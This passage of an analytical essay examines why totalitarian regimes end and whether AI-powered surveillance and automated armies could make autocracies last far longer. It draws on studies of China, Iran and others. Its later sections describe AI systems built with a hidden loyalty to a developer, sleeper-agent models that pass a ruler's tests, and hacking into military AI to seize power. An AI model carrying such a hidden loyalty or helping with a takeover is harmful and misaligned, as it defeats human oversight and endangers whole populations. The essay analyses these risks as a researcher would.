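China provides good evidence for this. Egorov and Sonin cite research showing that the Cultural Revolution purged the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre people. Another study of 12,000 military appointments found that Chinese leaders promote loyal officers over those with combat experience when they worry more about threats at home than abroad. According to a third study, the party partly escaped the problem after Mao by rotating officials between posts and promoting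 them on performance, though other researchers find that connections still decide the highest appointments.

The July 1944 plot to kill Hitler also fits, since officers in Berlin abandoned it once they learned that he was alive and could still punish them.

The model also helps explain a puzzle raised by the economist Mancur Olson's work. Olson compared a secure dictator to a bandit who has settled down and has an interest in letting his victims prosper because he will be robbing them for years. On its own, this argument implies that the most powerful dictators should have done the least damage. Egorov and Sonin reply that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were the most powerful of all and led their countries into disaster, and that the benefits of a dictator's rule tend to fall the longer he stays. In their model, a ruler can be secure because he has surrounded himself with people who govern badly.

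That is a reason to expect stagnation and catastrophe rather than an early end. It shortens a regime's life mainly when someone stronger can exploit the damage.

### When purges turn allies into enemies

The threat of punishment deters an official only if the ruler spares the loyal. Once the ruler starts killing people who have done nothing wrong, the survivors expect to be killed however they behave. In the formula, *c*, the extra harm that betrayal brings, falls towards zero. An official will then change sides for almost any reward, including a chance of staying alive.

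In Cambodia's Eastern Zone, largely loyal commanders rebelled once Pol Pot turned on them. Yet Stalin removed about 90 per cent of the Soviet Union's top officers in 1937–38 and met no challenge from the army. The police chiefs Lyushkov and Orlov saved themselves by fleeing individually.

Cambodia's purge victims revolted and Stalin's did not, probably because the Cambodians had more means to resist. The Eastern Zone had its own troops and bordered Vietnam, which was hostile to the regime. Stalin's police arrested Soviet commanders individually, before they could warn one another and far from any foreign army that would have helped them. Even in Cambodia, the revolt failed without Vietnam's army. Purges seem to do more to end the killing than to end the regime, because survivors such as Stalin's heirs want to prevent another purge.

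### War as a test that kills or strengthens

Levitsky and Way also argue that extreme leaders begin by taking risks a cautious ruler would avoid, but in their account these risks usually lead to a stronger regime. Revolutionaries generally take over a broken state. The Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside the main cities in October 1917. Most new governments that weak look for allies, but the Bolsheviks abolished private property, stopped payments on bonds and repudiated Russia's foreign debts, making enemies of the old elite and several great powers at once. Such attacks nearly always provoke a civil war, a foreign war or the threat of one.

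Levitsky and Way argue that if the regime wins, the war leaves it with three advantages. The leaders stick together, because defecting while the regime is under threat looks like treason. Leon Trotsky, the hero of the Russian civil war, despised Stalin, but he pledged loyalty to the ruling group even after it had shut him out. The army and police are loyal, because the revolutionaries built them from their own ranks, and the commanders are often party leaders. Nobody is left to organise an opposition, because war gave the regime an excuse and the means to destroy rival parties, landowners and churches. Most autocracies end through a split at the top, a coup or mass protest, and each advantage guards against one of these.

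The Soviet Union followed this sequence. The civil war destroyed the rival socialist parties along with the tsarist army and the landowners. In June 1941, days after Germany invaded, Stalin withdrew to his country house. By one account, he seemed to expect arrest when a few Politburo members turned up uninvited. They had good reason to blame him for the disaster, but they kept him in power. He later admitted that any other government that had lost so much territory would have collapsed.

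Cambodia began the same way but lost its war, as did the revolutionary governments of Finland in 1918, Hungary in 1919 and Afghanistan in 2001. All four were small states exposed to foreign armies, and Levitsky and Way say that four cases are too few to generalise from confidently. The theory can therefore account for both the Soviet Union and the Khmer Rouge, but it treats the outcome of the war as a matter of geography and the enemy's strength.

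One objection is that the winners were stronger to begin with and would have lasted anyway. Levitsky and Way partly answer this by noting that strong ruling parties, which many scholars credit with making autocracies last, often came after the revolution. Cuba's Communist Party was founded six years after Castro took power, and Mexico's ruling party took even longer to form. Revolutionary party regimes also collapse at less than half the rate of other party regimes, so having a party cannot be the whole explanation.

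The best test of whether war itself strengthens revolutionary regimes would be to look at ones that avoided it. Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau more or less did so by moderating their programmes, and all three were prone to coups and splits. Armies overthrew only two of the twenty regimes, those in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau. But Levitsky and Way regard all three as borderline revolutions, so this evidence is thin.

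Levitsky and Way's theory explains how a regime can survive its own crimes, but not why it kills. The Great Terror began about sixteen years after the civil war had given the Soviet regime its advantages, and Stalin ended it without losing any of them. Levitsky and Way add that these advantages, starting with the unity of the leaders, wear away as the founders die and the threats recede. In 1989 veterans of the Long March, the Chinese communists' retreat of the 1930s, united the leadership behind shooting the protesters in Beijing, while Gorbachev, born in 1931, had no comparable veterans in the Soviet leadership.

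### Caplan's answer: richer neighbours and the problem of succession

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Caplan takes up his own question of whether the brevity was inherent or accidental. He argues that only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to keep these governments in power, and that most of it served to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. People resist that, so the rulers had to make their threats believable by carrying them out on a massive scale. Some victims, such as aristocrats, could not have changed even if they had wanted to, because they could not change their parentage. If he is right, heirs who no longer want to transform people in this way can stop most of the killing at little risk to themselves.

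*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, summarises the argument that totalitarian regimes ended either because a foreign power defeated them or because new leaders relaxed the system after the old dictator had gone. On this account, the new leaders did so because they could see that freer countries were doing better.

In a 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, *Economist Bryan Caplan thinks education is mostly pointless showing off*, Caplan said that totalitarian economies are uncreative and at best maintain existing living standards, so they fall further behind freer rivals each year. Those rivals gain a military edge, and anyone who can see abroad notices the difference. He thinks morale in the inner circle matters most in practice, and that the Soviet Union could have carried on as it was if the people at the top had not lost faith in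 it.

A dictator who foresaw this might cut his heirs off from the outside world to keep them from making the comparison. But then the country would miss what its rivals were learning and fall dangerously behind. Caplan calls this problem the "totalitarian dilemma" (Econlib).

Two developments would let a totalitarian regime last longer. Technology might solve the problem of succession, by letting a ruler live far longer or by letting the regime shape people's behaviour and watch them more closely. Or there might be no freer country for comparison, because a single government ruled the world or because all governments were totalitarian. Caplan told Wiblin and Harris that such an order might last 1,000 or even 10,000 years.

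He also suggests how such a world government could arise. Fascists and communists both persuaded people that a grave danger demanded great sacrifices, and fear of climate change or engineered plagues might similarly lead governments to unite and watch their citizens closely. He therefore opposes merging states into larger unions.

Caplan puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism at 5 per cent over the next thousand years, or about half a per cent per century if spread evenly. 80,000 Hours thinks the figure is much lower, since most long-lasting tyrannies would still end eventually. It also argues that closer cooperation between states might be worth some risk because it could help to prevent other catastrophes. A later version of its profile stresses that a perpetual regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home and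 social change. Ilya Somin, writing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, largely agrees with Caplan about the mechanism and points out that most of a world government's subjects would never have lived in a long-established democracy. Even so, he puts the chance of such a government turning totalitarian within a century or two at far less than 50 per cent.

### Where the argument runs into trouble

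Caplan's account fits the end of the Soviet Union much better than the end of the terror. Gorbachev travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and toured Canadian farms in 1983, and saw how far behind his country was. The thaw of 1953, by contrast, owed more to fear of another Stalin than to envy of the West. In China, Deng Xiaoping's visits to Japan and the United States in 1978 and 1979 may have shaped his economic reforms, but they came after Hua had arrested the Gang of Four in 1976.

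If the terror ended because leaders feared being purged, a world government would not remove that cause. Heirs who had spent years wondering whether they would be next would want the purges to stop even if no richer country existed.

North Korea also fits Caplan's theory poorly, but for different reasons. Kim Jong-un went to school in Switzerland, a rich, free country, yet he did not soften the regime. North Korea also fell far behind its rivals without being conquered. The historian Fyodor Tertitskiy, on El Podcast's *How North Korea's Dictatorship Endures*, attributes its survival to isolation, terror, rewards for the elite and nuclear deterrence. Deterrence weakens the military half of the dilemma, because a poor state that can threaten a nuclear attack does not need to keep up with its neighbours in much else. South Korea's wealth may have discouraged a thaw, because North Korea's leaders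 feared being absorbed by the South.

Caplan (2010) argues that the Soviet Union collapsed because its later leaders were not ruthless enough. In his view, the regime was most stable when its elite behaved worst, and Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and, like Kim Jong-il, stayed in power. A reader of his post asked how such a system came to promote a man like Gorbachev.

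One explanation in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, a discussion of George Orwell's *1984*, is that the most ruthless man wins the first struggle for power and then eliminates everyone nearly as ruthless, so his successor is bound to be milder. On this account, a family dynasty like North Korea's can avoid this by training its heir. One reader doubted this, because a founder's exceptional brutality is unlikely to reappear in his son. Caplan replied that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, while settled regimes attract cautious opportunists. He thinks hereditary rulers face the least selection for ruthlessness and are the most likely to give up power peacefully, which would make the Kims an exception.

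Selection of this kind may explain Gorbachev, but it fails for 1953. Beria, who began the thaw, was as ruthless as anyone alive.

Ruthlessness is not always enough either. Ceaușescu had his forces fire on crowds in December 1989, but the army changed sides and a firing squad shot him on Christmas Day. China's leaders gave a similar order in June 1989 and kept power because enough soldiers obeyed. Caplan's argument concerns the leader's will, but the outcome in both countries also depended on whether soldiers followed orders.

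Levitsky and Way's work suggests another problem with the idea that a world regime would be the most stable of all. Foreign enemies threaten extreme regimes, but they also unite the leaders, and that unity fades when the danger does. A reader of Caplan's 2005 post made much the same point, that a world dictator would have no foreign enemy to justify his extraordinary powers. He could invent enemies at home, as Stalin did, but his colleagues would then have to worry about being named as enemies themselves.

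## What AI has done for authoritarian control so far

Caplan expected technology to prolong totalitarian rule partly by helping regimes watch people more closely. Autocracies have been buying surveillance technology for well over a decade, so there is now some evidence of what it does for them. The potential market is large. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74 per cent of the world's people living in the autocracies.

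There is fairly good evidence that better surveillance reduces protest, but little sign that it makes regimes last longer. The evidence on killing suggests that regimes with better surveillance choose their victims more carefully, but not that they become less violent.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), covers China. It matches 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. These include 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition firms.

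Comparing places with more and less of the software does not show its effect, because police buy it in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, security agencies' purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter.

Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside the police's control. They used a statistical procedure to find the combinations of thunder, rain, visibility and other conditions that best predicted unrest, especially on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same weather produced less unrest where the police already had more of the software.

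A one-standard-deviation increase in software cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. An equivalent increase in software and high-resolution cameras together cut it by half, while cameras alone had no such effect. AI bought by schools, hospitals and state banks also had no such effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments.

The estimate of a quarter has a wide margin of error, from almost nothing to about a half. It also measures a fall in how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not in unrest overall. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

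They also found that police departments that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and that more of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols, which bears on how many human supporters a ruler needs. East Germany's secret police, by contrast, reportedly had one spy for every 66 citizens. But the Chinese police were still hiring, and they needed the new desk officers to interpret the software's output.

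The firms that won these contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identifies 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 of them and the United States in 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate then too. This does not show that the software caused the deterioration, because a government that is cracking down may well buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year. The trade has continued to grow since. *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (Global Voices, 2026) cites research showing that 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance.

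### Fewer protests, but not clearly longer rule

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, compared autocracies around the world from 2001 to 2017. They scored each regime on how far it monitored, censored or shut down social media, filtered or shut down the internet, and replaced foreign platforms with its own. When a regime's score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of any anti-government protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 per cent, and the number of protests fell by roughly 6 to 10 per cent.

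This evidence is about control of the internet in general, and AI is only a small part of that. North Korea has the highest score, although hardly any of its people can go online.

One example is the Cambodian regime that Vietnam installed in 1979. After a fraudulent election in July 2013, Hun Sen's government faced large protests. It put them down by force, blocked Facebook for a time and closed internet cafés in one province. It then set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet and gave itself more power over telecoms firms. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the movement was already fading by July 2014, before the Cyber War Team existed, so the police and soldiers may have been the main cause of the decline.

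It is much less clear whether digital repression prolongs a regime's life. Frantz and colleagues found that a regime scoring one point higher on digital repression was about 1.3 percentage points less likely to fall in a given year, which would be a cut of about a third from the average risk of just under 4 per cent. But the result was not statistically significant under other standard methods. When they followed the same regimes over time, those that increased their digital repression were no less likely to fall than before.

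This suggests that long-lived regimes tend to adopt digital repression, and that it does little to prolong their rule. China's and North Korea's regimes had each lasted about half a century before they had an internet to control. A small effect could still have gone unnoticed, because only 41 regimes fell during the period.

Fewer protests did not mean fewer collapses, which is a little surprising because protest has become more dangerous to autocrats. Frantz and colleagues calculate that protests ended 16 per cent of the regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000 but 23 per cent of those that fell from 2001 to 2017, while the share ended by coups dropped to 9 per cent. Perhaps digital repression mostly prevents small protests, which would not have brought down a government anyway. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026)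 points out that protests continue in China, where demonstrators holding blank sheets of paper built a movement in 2022 despite heavy censorship and surveillance.

*Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) notes that most studies of these tools look at how rulers control ordinary people, not their own officials, although insiders have removed most authoritarian leaders.

### Targeted arrests or mass violence?

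A ruler who can identify the organisers of a protest may not need to shoot at the crowd. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) quotes an MIT economist who says autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because they can discourage unrest before it starts.

Frantz and colleagues cite Anita Gohdes's finding that Assad's government in Syria targeted its opponents more selectively where it could monitor the internet, and used more indiscriminate violence where it could not. The Social Science Research Council's summary of the book *Repression in the Digital Age* describes a more general pattern in which internet shutdowns accompany larger and less selective repression. The shutdowns may not cause the violence, since a government planning a massacre has good reason to cut off the internet first.

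Regimes that target their violence more selectively do not necessarily use less of it. Frantz and colleagues tested whether digital repression replaces torture and political killing, and found that digital repression and this violence rose together within a regime. They found no sign that the violence came first. They argue that better information makes violence less risky for a regime, because attacking only its real opponents provokes less anger among everyone else. In Egypt, the government installed spying software on dissidents' phones and used what it learned to arrest at least 33 of them.

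Technology does not determine how a regime behaves, though. Daminov's *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?* (2024) compared 83 non-democratic regimes and found that some technologically advanced ones rarely used covert repression, while some much less advanced ones used it far more.

Frantz and colleagues relied on experts' ratings of torture and political killing, which do not measure how many people died. Their results are therefore weak evidence about mass killing, and surveillance could plausibly raise or lower the death toll. Most of the mass killings van der Maat studied were part of wars against guerrillas, and an army that could tell guerrillas from villagers might kill fewer villagers. But the Khmer Rouge and the Nazis chose most of their victims by class or ancestry, and better surveillance would have helped them find more of these people.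 Stalin's police had quotas to fill in 1937, and a lack of information did little to limit their killing.

China's campaign in Xinjiang, its far-western region, is the clearest case of AI-assisted repression on a mass scale. From 2017 the authorities detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. A police data platform helped choose whom to detain, but the arrests were hardly targeted. According to leaked government documents, the platform flagged about 24,000 people as suspicious in one week, and the authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to camps. There is no evidence of killing on a scale close to that of the regimes described earlier. Xinjiang suggests that a state with good surveillance can repress a whole people without mass killing, though China's leaders may have had other reasons not to kill.

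### The calibration dilemma

Surveillance software makes mistakes, and Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that these mistakes permanently limit what it can do for a ruler. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a cut-off. If the police set it low, they harass many innocent people, who become angry, and if they set it high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

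It is severe because active opponents are rare. Suppose they make up a share *p* of the population, the system catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else. Then:

share of flagged people who are real opponents = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

In one of their illustrations, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real opponents. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only one flagged person in a thousand is a real opponent. (These are invented numbers. Measured error rates for police systems of this kind are hard to come by.)

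Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. The system would still need a cut-off, but greater accuracy makes the choice much less painful. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, the same system would flag about 100 innocent people, and a police force could check them all. They reply that accuracy won't keep improving like this, because people who know what the system looks for change their behaviour, for example by using code words, wearing masks or leaving their phones at home. This seems a stronger argument than the arithmetic, although a system that learns quickly would also adapt.

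A more basic limitation is that the dilemma matters only to a ruler who minds punishing innocent people. Stalin began to worry about false cases only after the Great Terror had run for more than a year. A regime willing to kill on that scale might see a system that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the population as an improvement.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of the dilemma is China's pandemic policy. Phone apps gave each person a green, yellow or red code that determined whether they could travel or leave home, and errors sent some people into quarantine. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. Public anger grew, and after the blank-paper protests that November Beijing suddenly dropped most of its restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between tightening and loosening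 "threshold whiplash".

The example shows that automated control can provoke resistance, but the Henan incident was a deliberate abuse, not a prediction error, and many people were protesting against the lockdowns. The party also kept power and later detained some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is already good at confirming the identity of someone the police suspect, but they doubt that it can pick unknown opponents out of a whole population.

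### False data and human follow-up

Surveillance also runs into the dictator's dilemma, because frightened people hide what they think from machines as well as from officials. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with a censorship model and Chinese data. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports that the model was less accurate where there had already been more censorship and repression, and that its accuracy dropped most in crises, when people suddenly say what they really think. Adding more censored data barely helped. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) reports that adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China does not censor, did help. A censor can therefore partly overcome the problem by training its model on posts from a freer country's internet.

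Officials also distort the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to hide unrest when their superiors want stability and to exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems have reason to overstate how well the systems work. Invented figures misled Mao's government too, but a computer's output may look more trustworthy than a local official's report.

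Newer AI models are now part of this work. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned after their users asked ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool. The tool's promotional material offered its findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests abroad. Russia's Oculus system scans online text for banned content and the people who share it. Such reports show what governments are trying to do, but researchers have not yet measured the effect on protest, killing or the survival of regimes. The Chinese study ends in 2020 and the international comparison in 2017, before language models were in wide use.

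The systems in those two studies were also far weaker than those an AI-secured regime would have. They recognised faces, filtered posts or ranked suspects, and then a person had to decide what to do. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the labour needed for mass surveillance, but a regime still needs people to make the arrests. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), Lian argues that this dependence still leaves rulers vulnerable, because the people who enforce their orders can shirk, disobey or change sides.

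In January 2026, Iran's government still depended on armed men willing to fire on crowds to stay in power. After protests in 2022, it had installed AI cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, but many women went on defying the code. The cameras also did not stop millions of people from joining the 2026 protests, the largest since 1979, in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, though that figure is very uncertain.

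## War, coups and revolt if AI secured a regime

An AI-secured regime is a hypothetical regime whose policing, administration and armed force run on AI systems loyal to the ruler. It would not need men like those who fired on Iran's crowds, who could have refused. Nobody can measure how long such a regime would last, because none exists, but we can ask what conditions a coup, a revolt or an invasion needs to succeed, and whether AI would remove them.

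### What happens when a cause disappears

In any one year a regime might fall to a coup, a revolt, a war or something else. If these dangers are separate, their yearly chances roughly add up to the hazard rate, which is the regime's total chance of ending that year. A regime with a hazard rate of 7 per cent each year lasts about 14 years on average (1 ÷ 0.07), and its chance of lasting a century is less than 0.1 per cent (0.93^100). That hazard rate is higher than the average for autocracies, but close to the rate for the seven notorious regimes other than the Soviet Union, China and North Korea.

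If AI removed nine-tenths of the risk, the hazard rate would fall to 0.7 per cent a year. The average lifetime would rise tenfold, to about 140 years, while the chance of lasting a century would rise about 700-fold, to about 50 per cent.

Stopping coups and revolts would not cut the risk that far. The second and third rows of this table split the 7 per cent in the same proportions as the 223 regime endings that Geddes and colleagues counted. Coups, uprisings and insurgencies caused 59 per cent of those endings, and elections another 26 per cent.

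| What AI removes | Yearly chance of ending | Average lifetime | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 14 years | 0.07% |
| Coups, uprisings and insurgencies | 2.9% | 35 years | 6% |
| Coups, uprisings, insurgencies and election defeats | 1.0% | 100 years | 36% |
| Nine-tenths of all risk | 0.7% | 143 years | 50% |

Autocrats might also stop losing power through elections, because an autocrat who loses a vote can often stay in office if his soldiers back him, and loyal machines would back him.

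Invasion mattered more for the notorious regimes, since foreign armies destroyed three of the eight that have fallen. If invasion made up three-eighths of the 7 per cent and AI removed everything else, the hazard rate would be 2.6 per cent, and a regime would have only a 7 per cent chance of lasting a century. Eight cases are too few to tell whether that figure or the table's 36 per cent is more accurate.

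The calculation also treats the causes as separate, but they are linked. Crowds brought down Ceaușescu in Romania only because the army changed sides, so a loyal automated army would have stopped both the coup and the uprising. But making a ruler safe from his colleagues can make total defeat more likely, since Mussolini's colleagues could dismiss him when the war went badly and Hitler's could not.

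Uncertainty about the hazard rate also affects the chance that a regime lasts a century. Suppose AI is equally likely to remove nine-tenths of the risk or none of it. The chance of lasting a century is 50 per cent in the first case and almost zero in the second, which averages to 25 per cent. Averaging the two hazard rates instead gives 3.85 per cent a year, which wrongly implies a 2 per cent chance. A modest probability that AI works very well for rulers is therefore enough to make very long tyrannies a serious possibility.

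### Coups by officers and coups by engineers

A coup needs people with weapons who are willing to turn on the ruler, or at least to stand aside. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need for human cooperation. They focus mainly on seizing power, but their reasoning applies equally to keeping it. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and have to earn their loyalty. If AI surpassed people at all these jobs and obeyed only one person, he could replace everyone else, including the allies who had helped him.

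An AI built to seek no reward would solve the ruler's problem in Egorov and Sonin's model, where a competent lieutenant is dangerous because he can tell when betrayal would benefit him. Such an AI could not be bribed, so the ruler could have both competence and loyalty. Von Knebel (2026) similarly suggests in *Tearing at the Seams?* that the military advantage AI gives autocrats could make coups less likely and autocracy easier to sustain.

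The ruler might not have to automate his whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. By the same logic, a fairly small automated force around the capital might be enough to defeat most plots.

A dictator would be in danger while he replaced his troops with machines. Officers who can see that they will be replaced have a reason to act against him while they still command troops, much as the commanders of Cambodia's Eastern Zone rebelled once loyalty no longer protected them. People asked to help a would-be dictator have the same reason to refuse if they understand that he won't need them afterwards.

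Automation also opens new routes to a coup. A developer could make the systems secretly loyal to him, so that they appear to serve the state but obey him when he gives the order. In a scenario Forethought describes, the head of an AI project replaces his staff with obedient systems and has them build this hidden loyalty into their successors. Each generation then builds it into the next, until systems loyal to him are running the army's weapons. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. A plotter with much better hacking tools than anyone else could instead break into the army's systems, disabling some and taking control of the rest.

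These routes threaten a sitting dictator as much as an elected government. A conventional plotter has to approach other officers, any of whom might inform on him, but somebody who secretly controlled the army's AI would not need to approach anyone. The ruler would have to fear the people who train the systems, update them and hold the access codes, and they could quarrel with him or each other over who gives the orders.

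The ruler could run a copy of an AI system through thousands of staged plots to see whether it ever betrayed him, which he could not do with a general. But a system with a hidden loyalty might pass every test, and unless the ruler were an expert himself, he would have to trust whoever ran the tests. He would then face Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma with the testers, as other dictators have with their secret police.

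Systems from one supplier may share a weakness that lets a hacker take control of most of them at once. Buying from several suppliers would reduce that risk, and Forethought recommends it to democracies. For a dictator, though, each extra supplier is another group with access to his army.

The total risk of a coup would probably still fall, because a ruler can watch a few dozen engineers more closely than several thousand officers. But each engineer could do far more harm than an officer, so it would be rash to assume that the risk would fall by nine-tenths.

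### Systems that refuse, and suppliers that cut them off

Forethought proposes training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or planting secret loyalties. It also proposes that no single person should command enough military AI to seize power. AI systems trained this way might be better than soldiers at refusing unlawful orders in one respect, because nobody can threaten them with execution.

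Under an established dictatorship this protection is much weaker, because the ruler makes the law. A system trained to follow the law would have had to decide whether Hitler's private note authorising the killing of patients counted as law, and if the system had refused, he could have signed a proper one. Forethought notes that today's military AI leaves such judgements to its human operators. It also admits that a powerful leader could strip out many of the safeguards, and says that its analysis of them is specific to democracies. Refusal seems useful mainly before a takeover, because a ruler who controls the training can train the system not to refuse.

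Outsiders could keep some of that control. Most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan that rely on Dutch machines, and only a few countries can train the strongest models, so most dictators would have to buy or rent the chips and models needed to secure their regimes with AI. Forethought points out that a government cannot unilaterally change a supplier's terms of service, so a company or its home state could forbid some uses and withdraw the system if the ruler ignored the ban.

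A dictator who relied on foreign AI would depend on its supplier, much as Eastern Europe's communist governments depended on Soviet troops. That dependence kept those governments in power for forty years, until Gorbachev, because Moscow wanted them there. An AI supplier may likewise want to keep a useful dictator in power. China armed the Khmer Rouge throughout their rule and after it. Cutting off supplies would also work slowly, since installed chips last for years and a model on the ruler's own computers can run without the supplier's permission. Dependence on suppliers could restrain a small dictatorship whose supplier disapproved of it, but it would do little to restrain a regime in the country that makes the models.

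### Revolt without soldiers to win over

Unarmed crowds win when the men sent to shoot them refuse, and strikers win when the regime depends on their work. AI could remove both conditions. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, compares autonomous weapons to the imperial practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group, who would be more willing to use violence against the people they policed. Robots would give any ruler such a force, and they would be hard to bribe. Forethought adds that AI workers could replace strikers.

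Even without AI, armed revolt may have been a weaker check on rulers than people suppose. Von Knebel reports little connection between how many guns a country's citizens own and whether it is a democracy. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people under Muammar Gaddafi, but the rebels of 2011 still needed NATO aircraft to defeat him. Others reply that the threat of revolt can restrain a ruler even if the rebels would lose, as long as suppressing them would do him serious damage. An automated army would reduce that damage too.

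Von Knebel gives more weight to the rulers' need for mass armies. European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars, when governments were asking millions of men to fight and had to offer something in return. A ruler with robot soldiers would not have to make such concessions.

The best objection came from a reader of the LessWrong essay, who argued that holding territory depends on persuading its people to accept the government. The reader argued that guerrillas can ruin a mine, railway or power line faster than an occupier can guard it, so no practical number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the owner was willing to kill or drive out everyone nearby. Another reader replied that the outcome then depends on whether the owner would do that.

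The objection is strong for an ordinary autocrat, who wants subjects who work and pay taxes, but much weaker for the kind of regime that killed millions. Even for the Nazis, a shortage of troops helped to stop the Zamość expulsions and the starving of whole cities. A regime with plenty of machines would not be short of guards or workers, so the machines that made revolt hopeless could also remove a reason to keep people alive.

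According to the essay, individual hackers and saboteurs would still be able to do a great deal of damage. But an organised group would have to take power afterwards, and most rebels who have taken power had a foreign base or sponsor.

### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

In early 2026 foreign forces captured one autocrat and killed another, and both regimes survived. On 3 January American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife and took them to the United States, where they are in pre-trial detention, according to the UN human rights office (OHCHR). His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. According to *Venezuela's acting leader, at UN for first address, promises elections* (Batschke 2026), she has since formed a close working relationship with President Trump. Washington lifted its sanctions on her in April, and the two governments have announced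 a deal that gives the United States a stake in Venezuela's oil reserves.

The police and prisons changed much less than foreign policy did. In March, UN investigators found that nobody had dismantled the structures behind years of persecution or announced plans to do so (UN News, *Venezuela’s repressive State apparatus ‘intact’ despite leadership change*, 2026). They counted 87 politically motivated detentions since Maduro's capture (Reuters, *UN mission says Venezuela's repressive apparatus persists after Maduro ouster*, 2026). In September, UN experts were still documenting torture and ill-treatment of political prisoners (Moreno, *ONU advierte que la represión y los “colectivos” siguen intactos en Venezuela*). There had been some progress by then, but rights experts warned that it could be reversed unless the institutions changed (AFP, *Post-Maduro Venezuela accused of keeping 'repressive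 apparatus'*, 2026).

The regime may still end by negotiation. The United States backs a plan under which Rodríguez would declare the presidency vacant in 2027, according to RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026). At the end of October she was promising elections without giving a date, and MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) quotes her as saying that only someone who knew the state from the inside could lead the process.

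Iran suffered a much heavier attack. American and Israeli strikes that began on 28 February killed Ali Khamenei, supreme leader for some 37 years, and much of the top leadership. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) note in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that the regime named his son Mojtaba as successor within about a week. Mojtaba, apparently wounded in the strikes, has not appeared in public or on video since then and rules through written messages and deputies.

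Trump at first hoped the attack would topple the Islamic Republic. According to the Associated Press' *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (2026), power has instead passed to a core of generals and clerics who have served together for decades. In August Mojtaba Khamenei gave command of the Basij, the volunteer force that helped kill thousands of protesters in January, to Hossein Taeb, who had led an earlier crackdown in 2009. By early December an American blockade was still severely restricting Iran's oil exports, but Azizi's *Tehran Games* (2026) describes the supreme leader as consolidating his hold on power.

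Levitsky and Way's theory fits Iran well. Iran's is one of their revolutionary regimes, and its leaders united under attack. Venezuela's is not one of them, and it survived by accommodating the attacker. In both countries, thousands of officials, officers and police were still at their posts after the ruler had gone, with a successor to obey, and no foreign army stayed to replace them. The three regime collapses that Geddes and colleagues attribute to foreigners alone all came through occupation. Bombing and kidnapping can change the ruler, but ending the regime seems to need troops on the ground, as in Cambodia and Uganda.

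An AI-secured regime might be more vulnerable to this kind of attack than Iran was. If its systems obeyed one man and he had not arranged for anyone else to take control, a single strike could leave a large automated army with no commander.

### Rivals, deterrence and a single dominant power

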